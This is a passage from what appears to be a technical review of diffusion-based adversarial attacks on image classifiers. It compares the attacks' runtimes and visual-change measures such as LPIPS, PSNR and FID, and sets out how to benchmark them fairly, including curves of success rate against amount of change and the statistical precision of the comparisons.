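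By early 2026, attacks had become faster, mostly by running fewer denoising steps. HAM takes 21.6 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, and ObjectAdv takes 15.2. ObjectAdv-I takes 4.5 seconds and transfers slightly better than ObjectAdv, but its LPIPS is slightly higher. For a thousand photographs, ObjectAdv-I takes an hour and a quarter, compared with eight hours for DiffAttack and 35 for ACA.

Memory use has hardly fallen, but IDATA's 13 gigabytes cover 20 inverted steps instead of DiffAttack's five.

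These times come from different machines. The 2023 figures that Zhao and colleagues list for DiffAttack and ACA come from two different graphics cards. Wang and colleagues, who used an RTX 3090, list more than 200 seconds for ACA. A tester comparing speed should time every attack on the same card and include any tuning or fine-tuning for each photograph.

### Attempts to match the change

Some of the newer papers try to hold the amount of change constant. Pan and colleagues set a limit of 0.14 on the average LPIPS when they compare inversion depths. Going back 24 steps exceeds the limit, so they chose 20, which gives the best transfer of the depths within it. The same comparison includes DiffAttack, VENOM and ACA at several depths. Limiting the change is the right idea, but inversion depth is only one of the settings that control how much an attack changes the picture.

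Zhao and colleagues instead apply a threshold to each picture, counting a success only if the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is above 22 decibels. This corresponds to a typical pixel error below about 20 levels out of 255. The table shows the average success rate on five targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| | All successes | Successes with PSNR above 22 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 62.0% | 33.2% |
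| ACA | 58.7% | 6.7% |
| VENOM | 50.6% | 15.9% |
| ObjectAdv-I | 50.5% | 44.9% |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| DiffAttack with mask | 36.7% | 28.7% |

DiffAttack leads without the PSNR threshold of 22, but ObjectAdv leads with it. DiffAttack's pictures average a PSNR of 22.7, so the threshold excludes almost half of its successes. A threshold of 20 would exclude fewer and might put DiffAttack ahead again. PSNR also favours attacks that leave the background unchanged.

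The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues use FID instead of PSNR as the criterion, ACA's success rate is 43.8% and DiffAttack's is 25.5%, the reverse of their order under PSNR. It is also unclear what an FID threshold means for a single picture.

SCOOTER comes closest to an independent comparison among the works covered here, because it tested every attack on the same photographs and the same classifier. It rated ACA's pictures higher than DiffAttack's at about the same success rate, although LPIPS suggests the opposite. But it used only one setting per attack, so it can't show how an attack would do if it changed the pictures less.

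### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing attacks fairly requires running each one at several strengths and plotting its success rate against the amount of visible change. Five settings per attack are usually enough to show the curve's shape. They should vary whichever control affects the picture most, such as the inversion depth for DiffAttack, the bound for ACA or the step size for HAM. The curves then give each attack's success rate at any chosen amount of change.

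Suppose attack A succeeds 50% of the time at an LPIPS of 0.10, 62% at 0.14 and 70% at 0.20, and its authors recommend the last setting. Attack B has a published success rate of 66% at 0.16. B looks weaker by 4 points. A straight line between A's last two settings gives

$$62 + \frac{0.16-0.14}{0.20-0.14}\times(70-62) \approx 64.7$$

so at the same LPIPS, B is ahead by about 1 point.

A test can legitimately pick the gentlest setting that fools the target on each photograph only if the attacker can query the target. An attacker who has only the surrogate can't know which setting worked, so a test of transfer has to use the same setting for every photograph or choose each setting from the surrogate's output.

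The measure of change should be one that none of the attacks optimises. IDATA optimises LPIPS, so a comparison that includes it should not rely on LPIPS alone, and can add SSIM or a distance between DINOv2 features. If two measures rank the attacks differently, the result to report is that the ranking depends on the measure.

The tester must also use the same photographs at the same size, the same surrogate and the same targets for every attack. The tester should leave out photographs that a target misclassifies even before the attack, and report convolutional networks and transformers separately, since the VGG-19 test shows how much a combined average can hide. Every attack should get the same amount of tuning, on classifiers that don't appear in the final results. It also helps to test the generator's unaltered reconstructions, with and without each defence.

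Small differences need enough photographs. If two attacks get different results on 20% of a thousand photographs, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

$$\sqrt{0.2/1000} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

A gap of less than about 3 points on one target could then be chance, or less than about 5 points with 300 photographs. Averaging over more targets reduces the effect of chance less than expected, because the attack tends to fail on the same difficult photographs for all of them.

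The computing time is manageable: running five settings on 300 photographs takes about 12 hours with DiffAttack and about 2 hours with ObjectAdv-I. Testing all the settings on 300 photographs and then running only the matched settings on all thousand would save time without making the comparison at those settings less precise.

Finally, people check the labels and look for visible tampering, but only at the matched settings. If raters find one attack's pictures much easier to spot, the attacks weren't matched in visible change, even if their LPIPS scores were. The tester can then move the more visible attack to a gentler setting on its curve and compare the success rates again.
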